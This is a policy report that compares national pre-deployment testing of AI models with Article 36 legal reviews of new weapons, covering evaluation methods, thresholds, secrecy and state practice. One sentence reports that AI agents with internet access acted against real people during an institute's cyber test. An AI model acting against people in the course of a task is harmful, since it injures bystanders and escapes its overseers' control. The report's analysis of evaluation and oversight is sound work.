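# Making national pre-deployment reviews of AI systems consistent with each other

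## What the national reviews are and what consistency between them means

A pre-deployment review is an assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a government carries out or commissions before the developer releases the model. The practice is about three years old. The UK opened its AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. The government renamed it in 2026, and NIST's page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The European Union has its AI Office. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten countries besides the UK with an organisation modelled on AISI, including France and Japan. In this report, "national institute"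 refers to any of these bodies, though the EU is not a nation.

Each institute works for its own government, with its own methods and secrecy rules. Two institutes can examine the same model and reach different conclusions. Legal reviews of new weapons have worked in a similar way for decades, with many states carrying out separate national checks under one treaty rule.

### Legal review of weapons

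Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine "whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds that state. This duty applies to every party to the Protocol, which includes most of the world's states. In *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that the duty also applies to all other states, because no state may use illegal weapons and a state can hardly comply with that ban without checking the weapons it acquires.

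The duty covers weapons of every type and how forces will use them, because a weapon that is lawful in one use can be unlawful in another. A rifle bought off the shelf counts as new if it is new to the buyer, and an old weapon counts as new after a modification that changes its function. A state that joins a new treaty may also have to re-examine weapons it already owns. The reviewer judges normal or expected use and need not foresee every possible abuse.

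States must review a weapon before they use it, and the ICRC wants them to do so much earlier. A state that makes its own weapons should review them at the design stage, again as prototypes appear, and in any case before it signs a production contract. A state that buys weapons should finish its review before it signs the purchase agreement. In the ICRC's reading, the buyer must also do its own review and cannot simply rely on the manufacturer's legal opinion, "nor on another State's evaluation".

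The reviewer first asks whether a treaty or customary rule specifically bans or restricts the weapon. If none does, the reviewer turns to the general rules, such as the bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target. If no rule applies at all, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still do. The evidence is largely physical and covers the weapon's accuracy, its failure rate, the area it affects, the wounds it causes and the damage it does to the environment. According to the ICRC's 2021 factsheet *Legal Review of New Weapons*, a state must give effect to the decision, whether that means approving the weapon, halting the purchase, demanding changes or restricting use.

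Article 36 contains no instructions on how to do any of this. The ICRC interprets it as requiring at least a formal standing procedure, and states have worked out the rest in their own ways.

### Testing a model before release

A national institute makes no such legal determination when it tests an AI model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) sets out the steps of a review and includes a disclaimer that the science was too young for an outside test to certify a model as safe. techUK, a trade association, wrote in 2024 that AISI was not a regulator and that the developer decided whether to release a model. In October 2026, AISI still wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

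The first step in a review is getting access to the model. AISI has no legal power to compel a company to hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. The level of access can vary too. AISI asks for a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, alongside the version meant for the public. It also wants to switch safeguards off, train the model further on chosen tasks, and talk regularly with the engineers who know the model best. The version tested matters as well. In 2026, AISI published pre-deployment results on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the model) that those results did not cover.

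Next the institute chooses its tests. AISI starts from a "risk model", an account of how one of the model's abilities could lead to real-world harm, and looks for tests that measure that ability. Both AISI and CAISI concentrate on help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. The cheapest tests are sets of questions that software can grade. In agent tests, the model gets tools and a task, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find a string of text hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Human uplift studies, the slowest of all, compare people who have the model's help with people who have only, say, an internet search. AISI's 2024 plan arranged these tests in tiers. Automated tests would take one to two weeks including the report, and a worrying result would trigger one to two weeks of partly manual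 testing and then, if needed, several weeks of intensive work.

The next step is elicitation, which means prompting and equipping a model so that a test shows what it can really do. A tester may reword instructions, supply a command line, let the model try several times and keep the best answer, or have several copies criticise each other's work. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) cites research that found the gains to be about as large as those from using five to twenty times as much computing power in training. It also calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods are often inconsistent. A tester who tunes prompts on the tasks used for scoring will overstate the model's ability, so careful testers keep the two sets of tasks separate.

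Scoring requires judgment. A second AI model usually grades answers to open-ended questions, using a marking scheme that experts have written, and the institute has to check those grades against human ones. Someone must also decide what counts as solving a task. A model that succeeds on half its attempts at every task scores 50% if the score is the average over attempts, but about 94% if a task counts as solved when any one of four independent attempts succeeds.

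The review ends with a report. AISI drafts the outline, including the form of the expected claims, before the model arrives, partly for quality and partly because there is little time once testing begins. The report on OpenAI's o1 model from US AISI (2024), CAISI's predecessor, which tested the model jointly with the UK, is a fair example. It describes how the testers built the agent, how many times they ran each task and at what cost, how they expressed uncertainty, and which settings they used, before giving the results. The developer should hear the findings before release. The public may get a summary, and *Updates on AISI's work* lists many, including a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

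### Three levels of consistency

People who call for consistent reviews can mean at least three things by it.

Consistency between national reviews may mean that the institutes follow the same procedure, with the same tests and written instructions. It may mean that they get the same measurement when they test the same model, apart from differences due to chance. Or it may mean that they reach the same verdict, so that when one institute concludes that a model requires action, the others do too. A verdict requires both a measurement and a threshold, which is the test result at which the reviewer treats the model as requiring action.

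Two national reviews can follow the same procedure but get different measurements, or get the same measurement but reach different verdicts.

Two institutes could share every task and scoring rule and still publish figures for the same model that differ by a factor of six, if each set its own limit on the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) an agent can use on a task. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), AISI varied only this limit and estimated the length of cyber task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, the estimate was about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with a limit of 50 million.

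Security decisions can have a similar effect. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents with internet access had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has since resumed most of its work with tighter limits on internet access. The limits are sensible, but AISI had granted the access to match a real attacker's tools, so an institute that withholds it isn't running quite the same test as one that allows it.

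Specifying every setting does not fully solve the problem. Results are comparable when a reader can attribute a difference between them to the models and not to the testers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, separates two parts of comparability. Testers should always score answers the same way, but they may need to draw answers out of different models differently when the aim is to find the most each model can do. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and using it for both then gives a poor estimate of what the second model can do. The institutes therefore need to share a standard for how hard testers should try, rather than the same procedure for every model, and such a standard is much more difficult to write down. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark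 Evaluations* (2026) describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

The step from measurement to verdict fails for a simpler reason, as a hypothetical example shows. Four institutes each run a test of 100 tasks on the same model, and each treats a score at or above its own threshold as requiring action.

| Institute | Tasks solved | Threshold | Verdict |
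|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 50 | Action required |
| B | 55 | 60 | No action |
| C | 46 | 50 | No action |
| D | 58 | 60 | No action |

A and B agree perfectly about the model but reach opposite verdicts. C and D reach the same verdict even though their measurements differ by 12 tasks. An observer who sees only the verdicts would conclude that C and D run consistent reviews and that A and B do not, which is nearly the opposite of the truth.

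The agreement between C and D is also fragile. If both adopt a threshold of 50, D's verdict flips and C's does not, which reveals a disagreement that was already in their measurements. This is arguably progress, even though their verdicts would no longer match.

Verdicts can also differ by chance. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter, a score of 55 has a standard error of about 5. If Institute A repeated its test with new tasks of the same kind, the model could quite easily score below 50. Some disagreement between verdicts will therefore remain even when procedure, elicitation and threshold are identical, at least for models near the threshold.

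Weapons reviews have the same structure, except that law takes the place of the threshold. Two states could test the same cluster munition, agree on its failure rate, and properly reach opposite conclusions because only one has joined the 2008 convention that bans such weapons.

### Rigor, criteria and transparency

If verdicts alone are a poor guide, a comparison of reviews has to look at what lies behind them.

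Rigor is how thorough a review is. It depends on the evidence used, the reviewers' expertise, the time they have and their independence from anyone who wants a favorable result. A legal opinion based on the manufacturer's brochure lacks rigor, as does a model test that ends the first time the model refuses a request. A reviewing body's budget is a crude proxy for rigor. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

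Criteria are the standards a review uses to judge a system. For a weapon, they are the rules of international law that bind the state. For a model, they are the risks the institute has chosen to test for and any thresholds it has set. These thresholds are less settled than the law. In 2024, AISI described a full set of agreed thresholds as a "gold standard" still to come.

Transparency is what the reviewer discloses about its method and its findings, and to whom. According to the ICRC's guide, a party to the Protocol must share its review procedures with the other parties but need not share its findings about any particular weapon.

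A review can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it may be very rigorous but secret, or published but based on criteria that nobody else accepts. Without some transparency, though, outsiders cannot assess the other two.

### Who pays for inconsistency

The burden of separate reviews falls first on developers. A company that gives several institutes early access has to supply each with a version of the model, engineers to answer questions, and days or weeks in the busy period before release. If the institutes cannot use each other's results, the company repeats much of that work.

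A government is at a disadvantage when it can neither test a model itself nor interpret the results of a government that can. This could happen. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give AISI new models before release, but dropped the request in October 2026. If the request had stood and the companies had complied, Britain would have had to judge new American models partly on someone else's tests. The obvious source was CAISI, which had stopped publishing its reports by August.

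The public has the least information. If one institute reports that a model can do 40 minutes of skilled work and another reports 4 hours, a reader cannot tell whether the second institute tested a more dangerous model or let the test run longer. If only the first figure is public, the reader does not know that the results differ.

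## How states differ in reviewing new weapons

Article 36 leaves the form of a weapons review to each state. Most of the states it binds have no known review procedure. Those that have one differ over who should conduct the review, what evidence it should use and which law it should apply.

### How many states have a procedure

In the best-documented count, Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review* (2021) identifies at least twenty states that have a review process or have officially said that they do.

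Jevglevskaja's evidence is stronger for some states than for others. By 2006, nine states had confirmed to the ICRC that they had a review mechanism: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the UK and the US. She interviewed the reviewing authorities of four more (Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland). She lists the other seven because of government statements, mostly made in arms-control talks. Argentina, Denmark and Mexico indicated that they respect Article 36. Russia, Italy and Finland asserted that they comply with it, and Israel presented its approach in 2016. Denmark has since published its regulation. Russia's assertion came from a diplomat and is weak evidence of a working procedure.

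Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives a slightly lower figure of fewer than 20, but he takes it from *Keeping up with conflict*, a July 2019 article in The Strategist. Jevglevskaja's list is therefore still the more recent count.

The Protocol had 174 parties when Jevglevskaja wrote. About one in ten had a known review procedure, not counting the US and Israel, which are not parties. Some others may review weapons without disclosing it, and many may rely on other states' reviews, which the ICRC does not accept as a substitute for their own. Jevglevskaja cites India as sceptical of national reviews in general, and China and Brazil as sceptical of their use for autonomous weapons. At an expert meeting in 2016, some delegations argued that national reviews had limited value without common international standards.

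### Why the United States reviews weapons anyway

The US signed the Protocol but never became a party, so Article 36 does not bind it. Its defense department has nonetheless required legal reviews since 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains why. Even without Article 36, American forces must obey domestic law, the weapons treaties the US has joined, and customary law, meaning the rules that bind states through their general practice. A review before purchase helps keep unlawful weapons out of the arsenal.

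The US government calls its weapons reviews a policy. Buchan quotes its statement that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". If the duty were customary, it would bind the US even though the US has not joined the treaty. Those who argue that it is customary point to the very large number of states that have accepted it by treaty, and to an 1868 declaration that contained a similar duty. Buchan objects that few parties seem to carry out reviews, and that the only two non-parties known to do so, the US and Israel, do not call them obligatory.

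The ICRC's *Weapons and international humanitarian law* (2024) also derives the duty to review new weapons from every state's obligation to ensure respect for humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war. Buchan agrees that this obligation requires a check before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but Article 36 requires more. It applies from the study and development stages onward and covers every rule of international law that binds the state.

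The dispute has mattered less in practice than one might expect. The American policy has lasted for half a century, even though a department can rewrite its own policy more easily than a government can leave a treaty. Meanwhile, more than 150 states with a treaty duty to review new weapons have no known procedure for doing so.

### Nine procedures compared

Boulanin and Verbruggen sent a questionnaire to national authorities and summarized the procedures of nine states. Their list matches the ICRC's nine except that it has New Zealand and Switzerland instead of Australia and France. All nine are wealthy democracies describing their own procedures, so practice probably varies more among states in general.

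The details below date from December 2017, and some may have changed since, because states sometimes reorganize their review procedures. Norway did so twice between 1994 and 2003, and the Netherlands in 2007 and 2014.

| State | Reviewer | When the review starts | Force of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Commission of six defense ministry members | As soon as possible after a project begins | Advice, usually followed |
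| Germany | Steering group of ministry departments, led by lawyers | Earliest possible stage, then in phases | Binds unless overruled |
| Netherlands | Commission chaired by the Chief of Defence | On request from an armed service | Minister's decision binds the armed forces |
| New Zealand | Director of Defence Legal Services | When a weapon comes under consideration | Binds, with no appeal |
| Norway | Chief of Defence, with an advisory committee | Usually the concept or study phase | Advice with significant weight |
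| Sweden | Independent delegation | On request, preferably early | Not legally binding; requester can appeal |
| Switzerland | Law of Armed Conflict Section of the ministry | Drafting of specifications | Purchase needs a positive finding |
| UK | Team of military lawyers | Varies with the weapon | Formal written legal advice |
| US | Authorized lawyers in each service or agency | Any stage before purchase | No purchase until legal requirements are met |

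### Who reviews, and when

Eight of the nine states keep the review inside the defense ministry or the armed forces. In the ninth, Sweden, the government appoints a delegation that has the status of a separate public authority and reviews military, police and coast guard weapons. Its independence is limited, because its arms-technology experts come from the defense procurement and research agencies, which must submit their own projects to it. In the Netherlands, the head of the procurement organization sits on the review commission, so an official responsible for buying weapons helps to judge them.

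States also differ in the expertise they use and how they reach decisions. Belgium's six permanent members include a military doctor, a technology adviser and an adviser on weapons treaties. They usually all have to agree, and when they can't, the advice sets out the different opinions. In the Netherlands, a working group investigates, a commission approves the advice, and the Minister of Defence decides. The working group and the commission both act by consensus. In the UK, lawyers from the army, navy and air force consult doctors, scientists and engineers, who must confirm that the written advice reports their information correctly. A second lawyer then checks the advice. New Zealand relies mainly on one official, who consults specialists as needed.

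In the US, the army, navy and air force each have their own rules for reviewing new weapons. Lawyers in one service often share their reviews with colleagues in another. But a service that decides to buy a weapon needs its own review, even if another service has already approved it.

Article 36 permits all of these arrangements. Jevglevskaja (2021), in *Interpretation of Article 36*, concludes that the law does not require a standing review body, but a state that regularly develops or buys weapons must have a coherent way of examining them. Buchan thinks even a battlefield commander could carry out a review, probably with a legal adviser. He doubts this would work for AI systems, because the commander may lack technical knowledge and have no way to reach people who have it.

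The rules on timing are fairly close to what the ICRC recommends. Switzerland begins its review with the specifications and can review a weapon again after choosing a model or manufacturer. Norway repeats its assessment if circumstances change significantly. Sweden and the Netherlands wait for a request, which leaves the timing largely to the agency that wants the weapon.

Reviews can happen later than the rules suggest. According to *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), Australian reviews typically come late in the acquisition process, when there is little chance to improve the design step by step. The SIPRI compendium mostly records when reviews ought to start, so it can't show whether the nine states it covers review weapons earlier in practice.

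States also handle urgent cases differently. If the Belgian commission cannot meet in time, legal advisers can make the assessment without it, for instance when troops abroad need to use another country's ammunition. The Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK have fast-track reviews. The US has a quicker route for buying urgently needed weapons but no quicker form of legal review.

### Tests and the maker's data

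None of the nine procedures requires reviewers to run their own tests. Reviewers mostly start with a file from the manufacturer or the purchasing office, and the procedures differ in how far they go beyond it.

Germany has the most specific requirements for the review file. As a rule, the file must contain a complete technical description of the weapon, including its actual effects, its reliability and the risks that remain in normal use, and a description of its effects on the environment. Where relevant, the steering group also gets medical opinions on how the weapon affects the human body. In Sweden, the agency that requests the review must make sure the weapon has been properly tested, and the delegation can ask for more tests if the results are unscientific or hard to interpret. Switzerland and the UK can run additional tests themselves.

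American policy generally does not specify what evidence a lawyer reviewing a new weapon must consider. However, each military department must have an independent agency that tests weapons under realistic conditions. The defense department regards this testing as sensible military practice rather than a legal duty, but its results can give the lawyer more data than a manufacturer's brochure would.

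The Netherlands gave the most candid answers about trust in manufacturers. How far its commission accepts a manufacturer's data depends partly on the weapon and partly on past experience with the company. At a minimum, staff look for published information that supports the data. If the commission wants tests it cannot do itself, it can ask the service that will receive the weapon, a research institute, or the manufacturer, which must then follow the commission's requirements. The commission never accepts a manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is lawful.

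Several states also use other states' tests or legal reviews. Belgium may rely on other states' test results, but its commission draws its own legal conclusions. New Zealand takes other states' legal reviews into account. The Netherlands can treat a foreign government's legal assessment as an assurance, depending on whether that government will substantiate it or on past experience with that state's reviews. This comes close to the reliance on "another State's evaluation" that the ICRC rejects, although the Dutch commission still issues its own opinion.

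The Dutch commission does not usually consider a weapon's reliability, on the grounds that the procurement process already checks it to protect Dutch personnel and avoid wasting money. This gap is harder to defend, because a shell that is safe for the crew firing it may still fail to explode on landing and kill a civilian months later. A buyer concerned with the crew and the budget has less reason to check for that. The commission can consider reliability if it receives the data, whereas the German file has to include it as a rule.

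### What happens after the finding

The legal force of a review's finding does not reliably indicate its influence. Belgium's commission only advises the Chief of Defence, but he usually follows the advice. Norway's minister may set aside the committee's findings, but in practice they carry significant weight. Germany's assessment is binding unless overruled, but it rarely settles the matter alone because few weapons are banned outright. In most cases, the review supplies criteria for a decision that also depends on politics, military need and money.

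In the Netherlands, the commission submits its opinion to the Minister of Defence, whose decision binds all the armed forces. The possible outcomes are approval, approval with conditions, and rejection. Very few weapons or types of ammunition have received unconditional approval. The conditions go into operating instructions or directives from the Chief of Defence, and they can include a new review after a set period.

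The Dutch commission warns the requesting service early if the answer is going to be negative, and the service can then withdraw the request or propose another weapon. Counting only formal rejections would therefore understate what the commission does. A procedure that discourages unlawful purchases in this way might never record a refusal, so the absence of refusals does not distinguish it from a procedure that approves everything.

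The power to attach conditions matters because most weapons can be used both lawfully and unlawfully. New Zealand's reviewer can limit how forces use a weapon. An American reviewer generally cannot do so alone and can only advise on the training or rules of engagement that other officials issue. If a weapon fails review, Sweden's delegation encourages the requesting agency to change the design or restrict the weapon's use, and the agency can appeal to the government.

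### What counts as a weapon

Review criteria start by defining weapons, means and methods of warfare, because a device outside those categories needs no review. Dienelt (2018) notes in *The Shadowy Existence of the Weapons Review and Its Impact on Disarmament* that the ICRC's guide has no general definition of a weapon. States have adopted their own definitions, which differ.

Belgium's definition of a weapon includes anything designed to put a person or an object out of action, whether lethal or not. Norway's covers what is "particularly suited for use in combat". The Netherlands has no strict definition and reviews any instrument intended to cause harm or damage, however slight. Switzerland has no formal definition either, but requires that the weapon be new or modified in a way that alters its performance or intended use. In the United States, the services differ in what they exclude.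 The navy leaves out ships and aircraft that launch weapons, while the air force's list of exempt launch platforms also includes intercontinental ballistic missiles.

These definitions could determine whether a state reviews a dual-use targeting program, such as commercial software that analyzes drone images and suggests targets to an officer. Germany has a separate category for means of warfare, which are objects that directly influence offensive or defensive capabilities without being weapons. The program would probably fit this category, and Germany may review a dual-use system if its intended use clearly contributes to warfare. The Dutch commission would first have to decide whether software that only makes suggestions is an instrument intended to cause harm. The US Army's definition, from a 1979 regulation, required an intended effect of injuring, destroying or disabling, and it limited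 weapon systems to components that cause harm directly, so the program could easily have gone unreviewed.

Specialists are still working out which AI tools need a review and when a tool that keeps learning needs another one. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) examines reviews of cyber weapons for ways to answer both questions.

States give less attention to methods of warfare, meaning tactics and doctrine, than to hardware. The Dutch commission had reviewed only one method by 2017, and American policy does not specifically require such reviews. In both countries, lawyers advise on doctrine through other channels, so a method may have been checked for legality even if it had no weapons review.

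### Which law the reviewers apply

All nine states apply customary law and the treaties that bind them. They differ on whether to add human rights law, which protects people in peacetime as well as in war. Belgium includes it and gives special weight to the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Sweden and the UK also consider it. Switzerland may do so when police might use the weapon, and the Netherlands does so only where human rights law gives specific guidance on weapons. Germany's main criterion is humanitarian law. The US does not usually consider human rights law.

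Jevglevskaja argues against extending reviews to human rights law, because doing so would be unlikely to add to the protection that the law of war already gives. Her argument is plausible for an anti-tank missile, but less convincing for equipment that soldiers may also use against rioters in peacetime, when the law of war does not apply. The wording of Article 36 also supports including human rights law, since it refers to "any other rule of international law applicable" to the state.

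States also disagree about the Martens Clause, the 1899 provision behind the ICRC's fallback test of humanity and public conscience. In the ICRC's view, a weapon can fail review on this ground alone. Belgium's commission keeps the clause in mind but does not consider it separately, and New Zealand does not specifically consider it. The Dutch take humanity and ethics into account, though not necessarily under those names, and Norway's reviewers look at ethical concerns along with other non-binding considerations. American reviewers ask whether a weapon is meant to cause superfluous injury, is inherently indiscriminate, or is covered by a specific ban, but none of these questions concerns public conscience.

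I suspect few weapons would fail under the Martens Clause alone.

 No agreed test exists for the public conscience, and a purchasing office would contest a rejection that rested on nothing else.

States also differ on whether reviewers should consider law that is not yet in force. Norway's reviewers must take account of rules they expect to bind the country soon, and New Zealand's consider likely developments in the law of war. Belgium's apply only current law, though they reopen a case if relevant new information appears. Looking ahead can keep an army from wasting money on a weapon that is about to be banned, and McClelland (2003), in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*, explains that it keeps a state from being caught unprepared by legal change.

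That reasoning assumes the law will become stricter, but lately it has sometimes become less strict. SIPRI reports that Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first time any state had withdrawn from a humanitarian arms control treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then announced they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

Germany limits its reviews by type of weapon. When it ratified the Protocol, it declared that the rules the Protocol introduced apply only to conventional weapons, so in its view Article 36 does not cover nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Other treaties still ban chemical and biological weapons, and Germany neither owns nor buys any of the three kinds. The UK's reservation is narrower, exempting only nuclear weapons, but it has more practical effect because the UK has a nuclear arsenal.

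### One projectile, three procedures

A hypothetical case shows how these differences combine. An army wants to buy a foam-tipped round for its military police to fire at rioters outside a base in peacetime. The manufacturer gives a minimum safe distance of 10 meters. Thorough tests would show a risk of serious chest injuries at distances under 25 meters.

In Belgium, the round counts as a weapon even though it is not meant to kill. The commission asks for the manufacturer's technical description and can consult the Royal Military Academy, which fires such projectiles at stand-ins for the human body and models the impact on computers. The commission has used such studies before to recommend safe distances. It would probably find the problem, consider the right to life, and advise that the round is lawful if troops train to keep 25 meters away. The Chief of Defence could reject that advice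 but usually would not.

In the Netherlands, the military police would submit the request, and they also have a seat on the working group. If the manufacturer has a good record, the group might accept the manufacturer's figures after searching published sources, and the minister might then approve the round with a condition of 10 meters. If the group orders tests or obtains the Belgian results, the condition becomes 25 meters. Either condition binds the armed forces.

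In the US, defense policy requires a legal review of non-lethal weapons and data on their effects on people, so the lawyer would probably learn of the chest injuries. Human rights law would usually play no direct part, but if police forces already use similar rounds widely, the lawyer may take that as a sign that states consider them compatible with human rights, and so with the customary law of war. The lawyer could then approve the purchase and recommend training, but could not alone impose a minimum distance.

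Belgium, the Netherlands and the US would all have approved the same round, but Belgian troops would probably keep 25 meters away, Dutch troops would have to keep either 10 or 25, and the distance for American troops would depend on officials outside the legal review. The prospect of police use also brings in an additional legal test in Belgium, but in the US it can serve as evidence in the weapon's favor.

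Reviewers might also overlook some of the people at risk. The ICRC wants reviews to consider how a weapon's effects vary with sex, age and disability. New Zealand has no standard procedure for this, but its answer gives the example of a less-lethal weapon that might harm a fetus but not an adult. A test on a model of an adult man's chest would not reveal the risk to a fetus.

### Different obligations and different care

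Article 36 calls for some of this variation, since states have joined different treaties. According to the ICRC, over three-quarters of United Nations members have joined the mine ban and well over half have joined the cluster munitions convention. Finland's withdrawal from the mine ban can change the result of a Finnish review even if the quality of the work stays the same. The US is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so its lawyers have good reason to leave it out of their reviews.

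Norway's weapons reviewers have to examine, as far as possible, the problems that could arise when Norwegian forces operate alongside allies who have other legal obligations or interpret the same ones differently.

Differences of interpretation are harder to classify. Belgium and the Netherlands are both parties to the European Convention, but the Dutch give human rights law a smaller role in their reviews. Norway's reviewers check whether a weapon would cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The ICRC regards the ban on such weapons as customary law that binds everyone, but it is not among the three main questions in American reviews. Better testing would not settle either disagreement, because both are about the law.

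States that have the same obligations and interpret them in the same way can still differ in how carefully they review weapons. The differences show in whether anyone checks the manufacturer's figures, whether a doctor takes part, whether a second lawyer reads the opinion, and whether the review starts while the design can still change. By this standard, the Dutch treatment of reliability looks like a weakness and the British second reading looks like a strength. Neither proves that a state's decisions are better or worse, because the compendium describes procedures and contains no case in which two states reviewed the same weapon and compared their findings, and most of the records are closed to outsiders.

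Differences in how carefully states review weapons may also depend more on money than on attitude. The technical, health and environmental evidence for a review can be expensive to collect, according to the Strategist's article. The Dutch commission seeks extra tests only as time and resources allow, and New Zealand's testing depends partly on what its forces can do. Sweden's delegation handles only two or three reviews a year. A small state that buys a complex weapon from abroad may have no practical way to repeat the seller's tests, even if its lawyers are conscientious.

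## Secrecy about weapons reviews and the attempts to share practice

A small state that cannot repeat a seller's tests could learn a lot from the seller's legal review, but has no right to see that review. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to send each other the laws and regulations they adopt to apply the protocol. This fits the ICRC's view that parties must share their review procedures, but no rule requires them to share their conclusions about a particular weapon.

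Even the duty to share procedures has little force. Boulanin (2015) notes in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that weapons reviews are national procedures with no international oversight. If a state has shared nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it has a procedure.

### What outsiders can see

When states disclose their review procedures, outsiders can see who reviews a weapon, at what stage and on what evidence. Outsiders would also need the findings on particular weapons, which states mostly keep secret, to tell whether reviewers follow the procedure and how strictly they judge.

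Some states disclose limited information about their reviews. Sweden told SIPRI how many reviews it handles in a year, and the Netherlands disclosed that very few weapons had received unconditional approval. These disclosures show that a review procedure is in use, and the Dutch one suggests that it has some effect. Neither reveals anything about a particular weapon, so other states could probably publish the same information with little risk to their security.

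Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), argue that openness about how states carry out reviews builds confidence between them, even if they cannot reveal the results. That confidence is limited, because a rival learns that a state has lawyers, doctors and engineers looking at its weapons but cannot check their conclusions.

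### Why states keep the files closed

The most obvious reason for secrecy is military advantage. A good review file records how accurate a weapon is, how often it fails and where its users must not fire it. If reviewers found that a missile was lawful only where few civilians were present, an enemy who read that finding could protect its tanks by keeping them near civilians.

States also keep reviews secret to protect manufacturers' data. Much of the technical evidence in a review comes from the company that makes the weapon, which does not want competitors to read it. Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and proprietary claims also hinder the flow of information from industry to the state, so reviewers may lack data that outsiders would like them to publish.

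Legal exposure is probably a third reason, though governments have little reason to say so. Suppose an army's reviewers record that the foam-tipped round is dangerous at 12 meters, and a soldier later fires it from that distance and injures a rioter. If the review is public, the rioter's lawyer can use it to show that the army knew of the danger. A government that expects this may withhold the review or, worse, encourage its reviewers to write less down.

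All three reasons apply much more strongly to findings than to procedures. An enemy gains nothing from knowing that a military doctor sits on Belgium's commission, and no manufacturer loses a trade secret when a ministry publishes its timetable for reviews. Military secrecy therefore cannot explain why so few states have described their procedures, and it is more likely that many of the others have none.

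### The ICRC guide and the case against a single model

According to Goussac and Liivoja, some of the states that drafted Additional Protocol I proposed an international mechanism to assess whether new weapons were lawful. The proposal did not win wide support, and the Protocol left the task to each state. Since then, governments and outside experts have tried to make national reviews more consistent through guidance and voluntary exchange.

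In 2003, the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings together states and the Red Cross movement, called for "rigorous and multidisciplinary review" of all new weapons. The ICRC's guide followed in 2006 and drew on the practice of states that already reviewed weapons. It covered which weapons to review, which law to apply, what data to collect, who should sit on the reviewing body, which authority that body should answer to and how it should reach decisions.

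Boulanin still used the guide's order of legal questions nine years later. But the guide is not binding, and states depart from it when it suits them. New Zealand and the Netherlands, for example, give weight to other governments' legal reviews.

Some specialists think some variety is healthy. Boulanin cites two military lawyers, W. Hays Parks and Justin McClelland, who reject a single model for all states. States differ in their needs, money and staff, and McClelland argues that a uniform system would make it harder for each state to build the review into its own way of buying weapons. Parks thinks that whether a state has a review program matters more than the form it takes.

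This is a good argument against identical institutions but a weaker one against common standards of evidence. One state can review a weapon when it drafts specifications and another when it chooses a supplier, and both can still require evidence of how many shells fail to explode. Parks's priority also made more sense for states that had no review process than it does for those that have reviewed weapons for decades.

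### SIPRI's exchanges

Boulanin's paper came out of a seminar that SIPRI held in Stockholm in September 2015, with money from the German foreign office. France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, the UK and the US took part. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

The paper collects recommendations from practitioners in various countries, who advise states to start reviews as early as possible, to consult lawyers, engineers, doctors and military users, and to examine the manufacturer's evidence and run further tests if necessary. Boulanin added a checklist for weapons with automated or autonomous features. Its first item is whether the weapon can comply with the law in the normal conditions of its planned use.

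He also showed how far national definitions of an autonomous weapon diverged. Under a British military doctrine note from 2011, an autonomous system had to understand a situation as well as a human does, so no autonomous weapons yet existed. Under an American directive from 2012, a weapon was autonomous if, once activated, it could select and engage targets without further human intervention, and several existing weapons could meet that description. American and British reviewers could therefore have agreed about everything a weapon did but disagreed about whether their own government's policy on autonomous weapons applied to it.

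In 2017, SIPRI's compendium published the weapons review procedures of nine named states. This was a real advance on the earlier unattributed discussion among six states, but it did not make the reviews' findings any less secret.

### The expert meetings and the *Good Practices*

The Australian government took up the work next, convening expert meetings on the legal review of autonomous weapons in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva on 10 and 11 March 2025. According to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the published summary of the Geneva meeting, the aim was to improve reviews through the voluntary sharing of national practices. Government experts spent the first day presenting their countries' procedures. Participants also considered what the ICRC, civil society and academics were doing to support national reviewers.

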